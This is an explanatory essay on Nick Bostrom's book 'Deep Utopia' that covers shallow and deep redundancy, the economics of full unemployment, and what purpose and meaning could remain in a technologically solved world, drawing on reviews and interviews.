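# Shallow and deep redundancy in Nick Bostrom's "Deep Utopia"

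## The book and its two kinds of redundancy

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which advanced technology could make people unnecessary, which he calls shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do everything that people used to do for pay, better and more cheaply, but people can still do useful things for themselves and each other. Under deep redundancy, human effort is unnecessary for almost any practical purpose, including the purposes of hobbies, study and child care.

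Someone who loses a job to a machine still has a reason to go to the gym, since they would be less fit without the exercise. The job loss is a case of shallow redundancy. Matthew Hammerton's review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), reports Bostrom's example of tiny robots that condition a person's body during sleep. With such robots, the same person could still go to the gym and might enjoy it, but fitness would no longer be a reason to go, which makes the workout a case of deep redundancy.

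Deep redundancy requires more than AI that does everything better than humans do, though people often describe it that way. A robot that lifts heavier weights than any human doesn't make anyone fit. Exercise becomes redundant only when some technology gives people the fitness they would otherwise have to work for. Hammerton takes another example from the book, AI-directed brain editing, which would similarly give people new knowledge and skills without any study.

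In a review on a personal website, Calum Chace defines deep redundancy as the state in which no task, pastimes included, is worthwhile for humans. Bostrom's own wording is weaker. His web page for *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a condition in which "human efforts are not needed for any practical purpose". An activity can be unnecessary in this sense and still be worth doing for its own sake. The weaker definition is the better one to work with, because most of the book is about whether enough such activities would remain to fill a life.

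### What Bostrom takes for granted

Bostrom was born in Sweden and has a background in physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center for large questions about humanity's prospects, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about what might happen if the development of AI goes wrong, and in *Deep Utopia* he supposes that it goes right.

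To get there he skips three problems, which he listed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview. Alignment is the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Governance is the political problem of keeping people from using even well-aligned AI for war or oppression. The third problem is the ethics of digital minds, which concerns which AI systems, if any, have moral status and how people ought to treat them. The book "just brackets all of that", Bostrom said, in order to reach the question "What then?" He added that we should still spend most of our time making sure we get that far. His argument is conditional, so bad news about alignment would make the scenario less likely but would not change his account of life in it.

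The scenario begins at technological maturity, when a civilization's technology gives it "a level of control over nature that is close to the maximum" that could ever exist, according to the definition from *Deep Utopia* (2024) quoted in a Goodreads review. Even then, some things remain out of reach. *New Book Summary*, from the newsletter ToSummarise, mentions limits that come from physics and from the nature of our values. Status is the standard example, because not everyone can be at the top, however good the technology is.

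A solved world, in Bostrom's terms, is a world at technological maturity where people have also dealt with the practical and political problems. He includes political problems because a civilization could have perfect technology and still be a tyranny. A solved world can still leave some wishes unsatisfied. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom imagined two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a 200-meter yacht, the other builds a 210-meter one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. They are redundant as workers because neither could get a longer yacht by taking a job. If AI does everything better and more cheaply, nobody has a reason to hire them. Bostrom expects "something approximating full unemployment", with some exceptions.

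AI is not strictly part of the definition. Bostrom said in the same interview that, given unlimited time, people could reach most of the same conditions by writing separate software for each task in the economy. He thinks AI is the realistic route because building one system that can learn all the tasks is easier than writing a program for each.

Autopotency is the power to change one's own mental and bodily states directly. Someone who had it could remove a feeling of boredom without first finding something interesting to do. Bostrom's launch page for *Deep Utopia* (2024) stated the idea in its strongest form, that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity.

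### The ladder of utopias

Bostrom ranks utopias by how much of the human predicament they remove. Daniel S. Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a blog review for The Times of Israel, lists five of them in order. Anthony Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, an article for The Independent based on an interview with Bostrom, lists the last four in the same order.

1. A governance and cultural utopia has better institutions and customs, on feminist or Marxist lines, for example.
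2. A post-scarcity utopia has abundant resources, but people must still work to put them to use.
3. In a post-work utopia nobody has to sell their labor.
4. In a post-instrumental utopia people need not do anything as a means to something else, whether at work or outside it.
5. In a plastic utopia people can reshape their bodies, minds and surroundings at will.

The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points out that the term "post-scarcity" is slightly misleading, because physical resources, above all land, would still limit growth.

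In philosophy, something has instrumental value if it is a means to a further result. Most of what people do in an ordinary day has this kind of value. They earn money to pay the rent and brush their teeth to keep them healthy. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compared these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. No human being has ever lived without such necessities, and the worry behind the fourth step is what happens to people when they lose the structure these provide.

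Smith illustrates the move from the third step to the fourth with Bill Gates, who has no need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental utopia his teeth would be cleaned without any effort from him, and a pill or nanobots would keep him fitter than the gym does. The example works well for chores but less well for redundancy, because Gates can afford not to work but people may still want his work. In a post-work utopia, people can live without a wage and employers have no use for their labor. Shallow redundancy is only the lack of demand for labor. On its own it could be a catastrophe, since people whose labor nobody wants may have no other way to get food. It belongs to a utopia only if someone has already worked out how to share the wealth.

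With that proviso, shallow redundancy goes with the post-work step and deep redundancy with the post-instrumental one. Hammerton makes this match explicit and reports that Bostrom regards the post-work problem as "relatively superficial" compared with the post-instrumental one. The book description on the distributor's site, Simon & Schuster's *Deep Utopia*, follows the same order, starting with "full unemployment" and then introducing the post-instrumental condition with the words "more than that". On his own web page, however, Bostrom presents the end of human labor and the post-instrumental condition as a single transition. A visitor who read nothing else could conclude that a world without jobs is already deeply redundant, which the example of the unemployed person in the gym shows is wrong.

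The line between the fourth and fifth steps is harder to draw. Hammerton treats brain editing as part of the post-instrumental world, while Smith puts it in the plastic one, probably because overnight fitness and instant learning already involve reshaping bodies and minds. Without that power, people would still have to jog even if robots cleaned every house and cooked every meal. So deep redundancy, at least for exercise and study, seems to require some of the technology of the fifth step.

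The word "shallow" can also cause confusion. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander calls the worlds of most earlier utopian writing "shallow" utopias because people in them still have problems but handle them better. For example, goods are still scarce but the government distributes them fairly, and people still fall ill and die but have free, high-quality health care. Those worlds are near the bottom of the ladder, and everyone in them might have a job, so a shallow utopia in Alexander's sense can exist without any shallow redundancy. Hammerton counts even post-work societies among the "shallower conceptions of utopia".

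### Lectures, students and a fox

How confidently any of this can be attributed to Bostrom depends partly on the book's form, which is unusual for a work of philosophy. It is a story about a week of lectures, with a chapter for each day from Monday to Saturday. The lecturer is an older version of Bostrom, who told Kirkus Reviews that his fictional self "turned out to be a somewhat ridiculous character". Three friends named Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix gatecrash the lectures and discuss them afterwards, often at the public baths. Students interrupt with questions, and Alexander noticed that Bostrom sometimes plays devil's advocate by giving a student the objection.

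The lecturer also gives out handouts, including five footnoted pages on the prospects of brain editing as a replacement for study, and assigns fables as homework. In one fable, a fox called Feodor teams up with a pig to try to improve the woodland animals' world. In another, a very rich man leaves his fortune to a space heater, and the trustees, who have to work out what could benefit an appliance with no preferences, end up giving it a mind. According to Chace, a dean abruptly stops the last lecture before the lecturer has given a definitive answer on the meaning of life.

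A sentence from the book may therefore come from the lecturer, a student or a fox. According to Kirkus Reviews, this arrangement let Bostrom put some distance between himself and his ideas and attack them from different sides. He told Clearer Thinking that the book does not state a thesis and then argue for it. He wrote it more as an experience, to put readers in a position to think for themselves. He also denied that he was trying to sell utopia.

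The book is only partly fiction. Its philosophy is in the lectures, and reviewers generally attribute the lecturer's claims to Bostrom. This seems safe for the two kinds of redundancy, since Bostrom himself explains "shallow and deep" redundancy on a BCG Henderson Institute podcast. He also uses the terms "solved world" and "post-instrumental condition" as his own in interviews. Outside the book, he has said that he is "ultimately optimistic" about the chance of a desirable life in a solved world, though people might have to give up some values to live it. Readers should be more careful about attributing views on the meaning of life to him, because the lecturer runs out of time on that subject.

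### Why ask so remote a question

According to Hammerton, Bostrom gives two main reasons for writing the book, both in its opening pages. One is practical. Civilization seems to him to be "approaching a critical juncture", at which people will make consequential choices about the future they want, and he would like them to have thought about it beforehand. He told Clearer Thinking that if things go well, somebody will have to decide what humanity wants, perhaps a group inside an AI lab, a government, or some process that includes everyone. He fears that they might act on an off-the-cuff idea or their mood at the time. The book's "secret purpose", he said, is to be something for such a group to read first.

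The other reason would hold even if nobody ever came near a solved world. Bostrom says that deep utopia can serve as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", in a passage from the first lecture that Kirkus Reviews quotes. Physicists use accelerators to create extreme conditions in which they can study what matter is made of, and Bostrom wants to study what our values are made of in the same way. In ordinary life the components are hard to separate. Someone who runs every morning gets fitter and may also care about the running itself. As long as running is the only way to get fit, it is hard for anyone, including the runner, to tell how much each counts. If the runner no longer needed to run to be fit, any remaining reason to run would have to be something other than fitness.

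Bostrom has also put the comparison slightly differently, describing himself in press coverage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* as smashing values into one another to study their composition. This version sets values against each other more than it isolates them, for example by asking how much comfort a person would give up to keep a sense of purpose.

Either way, we have to rely on human judgment about lives very unlike our own, and Bostrom gives a reason to distrust it. He told Clearer Thinking that our goals and our picture of ourselves depend on where we are now, so a very different life can seem like somebody else's. A reader who recoils from a world without effort may have noticed that it lacks something of real value, or may only miss the structure that effort gives to life. Because the two reactions feel much the same, it helps to start with familiar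 activities such as shopping and exercise, where people at least know what they now get out of the effort.

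## The evidence from economics and everyday activities

In Bostrom's scenario, machines could end paid work by making people unprofitable to hire. A business hires someone if the work is worth more than the wage, and a wage can't stay for long below what it costs to keep the worker alive. According to Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines robots that understand tasks better than people do, finish them faster, and cost less than feeding a human worker. An employer would then lose money by hiring a person even at a subsistence wage. The reviewer thinks this conclusion shouldn't be controversial given Bostrom's assumptions about technology, although those assumptions are themselves controversial.

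People in such a world could still want more than they had. The two billionaires who each want the longest yacht are competing for a positional good, which is worth having largely because others have less of it. The Economist cites Fred Hirsch, an economist who argued in 1977 that such goods make up a growing share of what people want as they get richer, so people spend more time competing for them and prices rise. People could also spend much of the new wealth on housing, as they do in rich countries now, because land is limited. But none of this would bring back jobs, because a desire for more goods creates demand for the cheapest way to produce them, and that has included human labor only because nothing cheaper could do the work.

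### Keynes's forecast

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to choose to work less. In a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, he predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would need to work only about 15 hours a week. They did get much richer, and working hours fell by "maybe 25%", according to an estimate Bostrom gave Clearer Thinking. The Economist reports a larger drop in rich countries, from more than 60 hours a week in the late 19th century to fewer than 40 today, presumably partly because its count starts earlier.

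People took some of the gains as leisure, in the form of weekends, parental leave, longer education and longer retirement, but they spent most of them on consumption. "Greed has triumphed over sloth," Bostrom said. He partly attributed this to positional goods, since the fancier the neighbors' cars and clothes are, the more it costs to keep up. In the Overcoming Bias post *Keynes’ Forager Future*, Robin Hanson notes that Keynes knew people also want relative status, but seems to have assumed they would coordinate to suppress the urge.

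Bostrom's forecast of idleness rests on a different assumption from Keynes's, which weakens a skeptic's case that this record makes it likely to fail too. Keynes wrongly expected people to choose free time over more goods. Bostrom's forecast doesn't depend on that preference, because in his scenario extra hours of work wouldn't buy anything, even for people who wanted more goods.

### Comparative advantage

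A better objection comes from the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why a country can gain from trade even with a country that is more productive at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 pages or cook 10 meals, and a person can translate one page or cook one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could translate 10 pages, while the person could translate only one. Both sides therefore gain if the machine translates, the person cooks, and the person gets between one and ten pages of translation for each meal. By this reasoning, people would always have some work to do, however good the machines were.

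The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show that the wage would be enough to live on. Suppose an hour of the machine's time costs a dollar. Then the labor in a machine-cooked meal costs 10 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents to cook one, and the person earns at most 10 cents an hour. In general, if machine time costs *c* dollars an hour, and a person at their relatively best task produces a fraction *f* of what the machine does, the wage can't exceed *f* × *c*. Better AI lowers *f* and cheaper hardware lowers *c*. Food would get cheaper too, but growing it takes land and energy, which have other uses. Something like this happened to horses. After tractors and cars spread, horses were presumably still relatively well suited to some work, but it seldom paid for their feed.

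Wages are most likely to hold up if machines stay scarce, because then machine time is expensive and *c* is high. At technological maturity, though, people could presumably keep building machines until an hour of machine time cost little more than the materials and energy that went into it. Bostrom's claim in the Clearer Thinking interview that there would "just not be any demand for human labor" is still slightly too strong, because there would be demand at 10 cents an hour. But poor people couldn't live on that wage, and people who owned a share of an immensely productive economy would have no reason to work for it.

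According to Bayesian Investor, Bostrom thinks it unclear whether automating most, but not all, human labor would raise or lower wages. If machines do nine tenths of a job, the person who does the last tenth can get far more done and may earn more. But wages may fall if everyone who used to do the other nine tenths competes for the work that is left. Mass unemployment might therefore come long after machines had taken over most of today's tasks.

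Some economists doubt that the end point is near or that it would mean mass unemployment. Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of the consulting firm BCG, disagreed with Bostrom on this point when he interviewed him for BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*. Carlsson-Szlezak thinks the economic effects of technology have long lagged behind expectations, while Bostrom can imagine an economy that doubles every few months. Their disagreement is partly about speed, which matters more for policy than for Bostrom's question of what life would be like after the change.

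### Jobs that call for a person

Bostrom allows some exceptions to full unemployment. According to one reviewer, the book mentions jobs whose customers want the worker to be conscious, and jobs that may require a worker with moral status, meaning one whose interests matter for their own sake. For example, a patient might want a therapist who actually feels sympathy rather than one who only acts as if they do. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom gave the examples "priest, prostitute, politicians". Customers or voters might insist on a human in these roles even if a machine had the same abilities.

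Conscious machines could meet the first requirement, and probably the second as well, since many philosophers think that any being that can feel pleasure and pain has moral status. Bostrom therefore expects these jobs to disappear too. But someone who wants a human priest may not accept a machine, even a conscious one. The exceptions in the Bi interview are therefore more durable than those based on consciousness and moral status, at least while people still prefer humans. That preference could fade. Bostrom suggested to Clearer Thinking that people who got used to AI companions might eventually forget to ask whether the companions were conscious. Whether anyone could rightly make a conscious machine work without pay is a further question, which belongs to the ethics of digital minds that he sets aside.

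### A culture of leisure

In 2025 Bostrom put his view more bluntly than he does in the book. "The goal is full unemployment," he said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*, adding that people would need other bases for their self-worth and dignity. He can call unemployment a goal because he thinks both things people lose with a job can be replaced.

One of them is income. If things go well, earnings from capital and land could keep everyone in luxury. But if the population grew fast enough, wealth per person could fall back to levels that nobody would call utopian, however productive the machines were. The book raises this worry, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, but the Bayesian Investor reviewer complains that it offers too little analysis for readers to guess whether there is a good answer.

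The other loss is purpose. In a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Bostrom writes that the end of paid work would cause "one source of purpose to dry up". His remedy is what he calls a leisure culture, which would teach people to live well without a job. In the passage that Hammerton quotes, he writes that it would promote hobbies, spirituality and an appreciation of the arts, nature, food and conversation, which could all be "playgrounds for our souls". Bostrom told Cuthbertson that the change would have to start with the school curriculum, presumably because schools now prepare children mostly for jobs.

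He has some precedents for this. Children in rich countries don't work and neither do retired people, and hardly anybody regards either as a social failure. Someone in 1800 might have struggled to imagine so much leisure, as we struggle to imagine more. The Economist adds aristocrats, bohemians, monks and athletes to the list. Keynes, however, looked at the wealthy classes of his day and found the outlook "very depressing". The precedents are also only partial, because children are preparing for adult life, retired people often look back on a career, and aristocrats enjoyed a rank that most people lacked. It's hard to know how well leisure would suit a whole population without any of these.

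Still, the answer seems good enough to explain why Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the lesser problem. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes the day of a stereotypical British aristocrat, who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks the dog, plays snooker and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel by the fire. Alexander thinks this man is probably pretty happy. He never had a job, so machines that take over paid work would not interfere with his day. But he would lose one of his reasons for going out if a robot could walk the dog better, or if the dog could stay healthy and content without walks.

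### Shopping, study and child care

Bostrom looks for reasons of this kind in what people do in their own time. Ginevra Davis reports in her Arena Magazine review, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, that he finds a large instrumental component in much of what we call intrinsically valuable, and that these things lose their appeal when our presence no longer helps.

The ostensible purpose of shopping is to get things that suit the shopper. An algorithm could make better choices, an example that appears in the episode description of EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work (with Nicholas Bostrom)*. This is the least exotic of Bostrom's cases because it requires only a very good model of a person's tastes, with no changes to anyone's body or brain. Someone who likes browsing could still spend an afternoon in the shops with a friend, but they would choose a slightly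 worse lamp than the algorithm would have, and knowing this might spoil the browsing.

Learning would take much longer to become redundant. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom described what downloading a skill into a brain would require. A machine would first have to read the configuration of the existing synapses, of which there may be trillions, and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate how to change them to add the skill without damaging old knowledge or altering the person's character too much, and finally make the changes physically. Bostrom called this "a task for mature superintelligence", and until then reading, thinking and talking remain the best methods. Bi contrasted learning with intellectual work. AI might soon write a better interview about Bostrom's philosophy than Bi could, but Bi would still have to read the books to understand them.

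Once the shortcut existed, the only reason left to study would be the pleasure of finding things out. Bostrom thinks people with very long lives might want to ration that pleasure by saving some mysteries for later, like the last bottles of a rare champagne. In his own career, he has cared more about the answers than the search. In his late teens he decided that philosophy has a deadline, because AI or enhanced humans would eventually do it far better, so he chose to work on questions where it might matter to have an answer now rather than in a few hundred years.

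The result of parenting is a child who grows up well. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom writes that a "superintelligent AI could build a perfect parent substitute" and that it is "quite conceivable" that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Arena Magazine presents this possibility as a certainty, describing an AI nanny who is "flawed in all the right ways" and parents who always do some harm. Harm here means that a child with loving human parents would be worse off than the machine could have made it, though no worse off than such a child is today.

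This case is more disturbing than the other two because the inefficiency harms someone else. An adult who prefers browsing to the algorithm only gets a worse lamp, but a parent who says "I do this for its own sake" has to explain why the child should be worse off. Bostrom replied to Bi that a substitute, even one indistinguishable from the original parent, would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship. If that value is part of what is good for the child, the machine doesn't deliver the whole result, and ordinary parenting might do no harm on balance. The "DIY parenting" claim therefore depends on how much the relationship is worth compared with the machine's greater skill, which the quoted passage doesn't settle.

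### Exercise in full

Exercise is the easiest case to analyze because its benefits are easy to list. Suppose a woman swims three mornings a week because her doctor recommended it for high blood pressure. She finds that it also helps her sleep and puts her in a good mood. She likes how it makes her look, and she usually sees a friend at the pool.

In a solved world, tiny robots condition her heart and muscles overnight, so her blood pressure no longer gives her a reason to swim. She can also change her own mental states, so she can have the good mood and sound sleep without swimming. Her looks are slightly different, since part of the appeal of being fit is that other people aren't. The robots would give everyone a swimmer's shoulders, so neither swimming nor the robots could make hers stand out. She could meet her friend for breakfast instead of swimming.

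The feel of the water remains, and perhaps some pride. The robots have taken away any pride in being fit, because fitness no longer takes effort, but they can't replace her pride in having swum 40 lengths, because the swimming is part of what she is proud of. These reasons may not be enough to get her out of bed on a cold morning, or she may enjoy the pool more now that her health doesn't depend on it. We can't tell which from the example, and people who swim for the same reasons could find that they had cared about quite different ones.

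### The argument in steps

Bostrom doesn't set out his reasoning as a formal argument, so the following is a reconstruction. Its last two steps go beyond what he claims.

1. People do most everyday activities, leisure included, at least partly for the sake of a result.
2. In a solved world, technology could deliver each of these results at least as well without the person's effort.
3. If technology can do that, the person's effort is unnecessary for the result.
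4. So human effort would be unnecessary for the results of most everyday activities.
5. An effort that is unnecessary for its result is pointless.
6. So most of what people do would be pointless.

Step 4 is deep redundancy, and step 6 is what people fear when they hear about it. Step 1 rests on a handful of ordinary cases rather than a survey of how people spend their time, though most readers could add their own. Step 2 is a bold claim about technology, especially for learning, and parenting may be an exception. Step 3 is close to true by definition, provided people have access to the technology, because if only the rich could get the overnight robots, everyone else would still have to swim.

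Bostrom restated something like step 4 in a more recent interview with Coda Story, saying there is "no practical objective that couldn't be better achieved by machines". He then compared the future to a Disneyland with no human employees, which he said would still need children to enjoy it. The children do nothing to keep the rides going, but nobody would call their visit pointless, since the park exists for them.

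So step 5 is false as it stands. It would be true if the value of every activity depended on its result, as the value of brushing one's teeth more or less does, but mountaineering is a clear counterexample. Alexander points out that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and that everyone regards this as cheating. Climbing is unnecessary for reaching the summit, but climbers want to climb the mountain, and a helicopter can't do that for them.

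However, loving an activity doesn't always make it safe from redundancy. Consider a lifeguard at the swimmer's pool who enjoys the job. The enjoyment is distinct from the swimmers' safety, but it depends on there being a danger to guard against. If the overnight robots also made it impossible to drown, the lifeguard would probably feel foolish sitting in the high chair. Parents may be more like the lifeguard than the swimmer if part of what they love about looking after a child is that the child needs them.

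## What purpose and meaning could remain

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a purpose is something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's various abilities. He listed things people now take pride in, from supporting a family or contributing to society to small projects such as redecorating a home. Under deep redundancy, there would be a shortcut to nearly all of them, and it's hard to feel that a year's work on a house matters when skipping the work would give a better result.

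Bostrom's answer has five parts, which The Independent calls "five rings of defence". A reader's notes on Goodreads list them as hedonic valence (how pleasant an experience is), experience texture (what else the experience contains), autotelic activity (activity done for its own sake), artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. Pleasure and rich experience could make a life good without giving it any purpose, while artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement are attempts to restore purpose.

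### Pleasure, experience and activity

Pleasure would require no effort, since a person with autopotency could turn it up at will. Bostrom admits that this brings to mind a junkie on a mattress, and he finds the subject intellectually uninteresting. But he told Clearer Thinking that pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures of technological maturity. Perhaps they would, but that would be weak evidence of pleasure's value, because they might have learned something about that value or might only want more, as people do with drugs.

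Experience texture gives the pleasure an object, such as beauty or truth. Bostrom points out that some traditional ideas of heaven have this form, in which people contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result. In *Book Review*, Alexander imagines someone who gains a great literary critic's judgment through technology and then spends eternity on the great books. A brain edit would replace the critic's decades of study, so the reader would only have to pay attention.

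Autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake, would also give them something to do. Someone who sings while cooking makes an effort, but nothing depends on how well they sing. The Goodreads reader applied this defense to their own favorite utopia, playing video games and building Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures that would capture a star's energy) with friends. Technology could build the spheres faster and produce the good mood directly, so the reader would have to want the activity and the company for themselves. They thought they might, but they found it less appealing to push a boulder uphill with their friends forever, like Sisyphus in the Greek myth.

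### Golf and other artificial purposes

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people in a solved world could set themselves arbitrary goals that include limits on how they may be reached, as games do. The easiest way to get a golf ball into 18 holes would be to carry it round and drop it in, but golfers have adopted the goal of doing it with a golf club. Using a machine would then be no shortcut, because a ball that a machine put in the hole wouldn't count. Effort becomes necessary again, though only for a goal that somebody adopted in order to have something to strive for. According to Hammerton, Bostrom adds that AI could design the challenges to make full use of people's enhanced abilities.

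Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He thinks weightlifting stays exciting because nobody fully understands the biology and training it depends on. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training plan exactly how much they would lift in two years, a few people with ideal genes would compete to follow the plan, and missing one session, even for a parent's funeral, would put one of them out of contention. Team games would stay unpredictable for longer because of things like gusts of wind. But if people could also redesign their bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one, and the contest would mostly be about which bodies the rules allowed.

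Bostrom's account of golf suggests a reply, though he doesn't make it himself. If a game can forbid carrying the ball, it can also forbid forecasts and custom bodies. A league could issue every weightlifter with the same body, as some motor-racing series issue every driver with the same car, and the members could agree not to forecast the results. The agreement would be hard to enforce, and there might be less suspense if everyone knew that a perfect forecast was available. But most people who play sports don't do it for the suspense about who will win. Middle-aged runners enter city marathons knowing that somebody else will win. Alexander's objection therefore applies more to champions and spectators than to amateurs.

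### Purposes that come from other people

Bostrom acknowledges that some people would still call these purposes fake. A natural purpose is a reason to act that a person did not invent just to have something to do. In his simplest example, A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes for A to do a certain thing personally. A can't delegate it to a robot, because then neither of them would get what they wanted.

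Bostrom called this example "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, suggested a wedding speech. If a friend lets an AI write it, the speech might be excellent and still disappoint the couple, who wanted the friend to put some thought into it. Similarly, if a tradition calls for its members to perform a ritual, they can't continue the tradition by building robots to perform the ritual. These are cases of sociocultural entanglement, and Bostrom expects most of the natural purposes in a solved world to come from it.

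Bostrom also suggested that B could adopt the wish deliberately, as a present to A, which Arena Magazine reports as the "gift of purpose". Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. In his version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the other has to climb it to prevent the sadness. The Goodreads notes give a harsher example of an artificial purpose, in which your friend will be in a pool of lava unless you prove a theorem in time without AI.

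The climber didn't invent the purpose, and the friend's sadness would be real. But together they have set up a goal so that somebody has something to strive for, as a golfer does alone. The climber could also take a shortcut by asking the friend to drop the wish, which a friend with autopotency could do as easily as they adopted it.

A useful test, not from Bostrom, is whether B would want to keep the wish even if A already had plenty to do. A father who wants his daughter to visit would keep it. He doesn't want her to send a robot, or a pill that would stop him missing her. Football fans who want their country's players to win the World Cup, Alexander's more natural example, would probably keep their wish too. The Everest pledge fails the test, at least until the friend comes to care about the climb itself.

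All these purposes depend on people continuing to want things from each other. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he isn't sure they will, because AI companions may become better company than humans, and a generation that grew up with them might see a preference for real people as a hang-up.

### Religion and the quiet values

Alexander thinks religious ritual, or something like it, is the best the book can offer people who want a purpose that no friend has set up for them. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf, for example. An atheist might instead honor a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

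Alexander worries that vastly more intelligent people might find out which religion is true. If atheism were true, the rituals would lose their point. If one religion were true, people would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would be like doing their taxes. He also asks how people could atone for their sins if they could edit out their tendency to sin.

Bostrom raises with Bi the idea of saving some philosophical mysteries for later. He doesn't apply it to religion, but it might help there too, since believers could choose to leave the question of God unanswered. It's doubtful whether their faith would survive this, because refusing to look up the answer seems different from trusting in God when nobody can know. The grandmother's wish is a more secure source of purpose, because it doesn't depend on any theology and she is dead and can't withdraw it.

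Bostrom says that some reasons seem too slight to build a life around now because more urgent ones hide them, as daylight hides the stars. People today have to fight injustice, prevent pain and get through their own chores. If a solved world took care of all that, he told Clearer Thinking, many "quiet values" might become visible, such as honoring ancestors and giving a beautiful shape to one's life. The aesthetic significance of a thing often depends on who made it and how, so a life that resembled a work of art would often require people to do things themselves. He thinks it would be right for people in such a world to give these subtler reasons more weight.

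The Goodreads reader objects that wasted effort is still wasted, and thinks people should become more sensitive to what they already value instead of lowering their standards. The comparison of quiet values to stars fits this view well enough, because stars don't get brighter at night but only become easier to see. However, the comparison presupposes that the quiet values exist, and people who look hard for them may imagine some that don't.

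### Boredom and boringness

In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs, and he still enjoys it after making hundreds of thousands of them. Chace reports that Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish boredom from boringness. Boredom is a feeling that autopotency could remove, while boringness is a fact about a life. Peer's life is extremely boring even though he enjoys every minute.

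A life full of boredom can still have a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), which now cites Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone who volunteers to be bored so that many other people won't be. Boredom is also useful because it lets people know they are stuck in a rut. According to a reader's notes on Goodreads, Bostrom considers replacing it with what he calls a prosthesis. The reader prefers to think of this as a warning light, which would give the same information without the unpleasant feeling.

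It is harder to say what makes a life boring in itself. One candidate is a lack of variety, but variety depends on the scale considered, since a universe of a billion copies of a fascinating planet would be rather dull. Another is a lack of discovery. On a very strict standard, only important truths that nobody had found before would count as discoveries, and a civilization could run out of those. But as the Goodreads reader points out, many people never make such a discovery and obviously still live worthwhile lives.

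Bostrom also thinks some kinds of value are renewable. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he says someone might find nothing new in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but that "the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday" may be as valuable as one from a century earlier.

If so, we need some reason to think better of the tea drinker than of Peer, since both enjoy the same thing again and again. Peer engineered his enjoyment, but people also set out to acquire tastes in more ordinary ways. A more important difference may be that tea takes up a few minutes of the day and leaves room for other things, while the chair legs take up most of Peer's time. Boringness seems to belong to a life as a whole, or at least to long stretches of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view about meaning, that a life full of good deeds would be less meaningful if it were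 as repetitive as the one in *Groundhog Day*. In another passage from Alexander's review, Bostrom compares life in a civilization that had stopped developing to a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules.

### Metz's theory of meaning and Bostrom's

Chace says that Peer's life lacks meaning as well as interest. If meaning were only a feeling, or whatever each person decided it was, Peer could have given himself as much of it as he liked. Bostrom therefore looks at the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's objective theory, on which people can be wrong about whether their lives are meaningful.

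Metz (2015), in *Précis of Meaning in Life*, presents the fundamentality theory, which holds roughly that a life is meaningful to the extent that a person uses reason in a sophisticated way and directs it positively toward the basic conditions of human existence. These conditions explain much else about human existence, as being H2O explains much about water. For example, light is fundamental to the environment people live in, communication and labor to the development of the species, and character to how a particular person lives. People can engage with these conditions by discovering them, protecting them, or expressing respect or appreciation for them. The formula in Metz's 2013 book, which Stephen Kershnar quotes in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, also rules out violating moral constraints against "degrading sacrifice".

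According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that life in deep utopia would fail one of Metz's requirements, that it be oriented toward the good in a way that "actually produces value in the world". For example, a doctor can't cure anyone if nobody stays ill. But it may not fail completely, because Metz, in his own summary, includes appreciation among the ways of engaging with the fundamental conditions, and appreciating something doesn't have to produce any further good.

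What counts as producing value is also uncertain. Someone who cooks dinner for a friend produces something good, even if a machine would have cooked a better one, but doesn't make the world better than it would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers a similar dispute about whether life can have meaning in a universe that already contains infinite value, where nobody could increase the total. One reply is that meaning comes from being the source of value, whether or not the total goes up. If that is right, the cook could find some meaning even under deep redundancy.

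Bostrom takes a different route. Hammerton reports that he asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, which would be easier in deep utopia than it is now. His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows for this. Another Goodreads reader gives the definition from the book, on which a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

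1. The purpose is encompassing for that person.
2. The person has strong reason to embrace it.
3. The reason comes from a context of justification outside the person's mundane existence.

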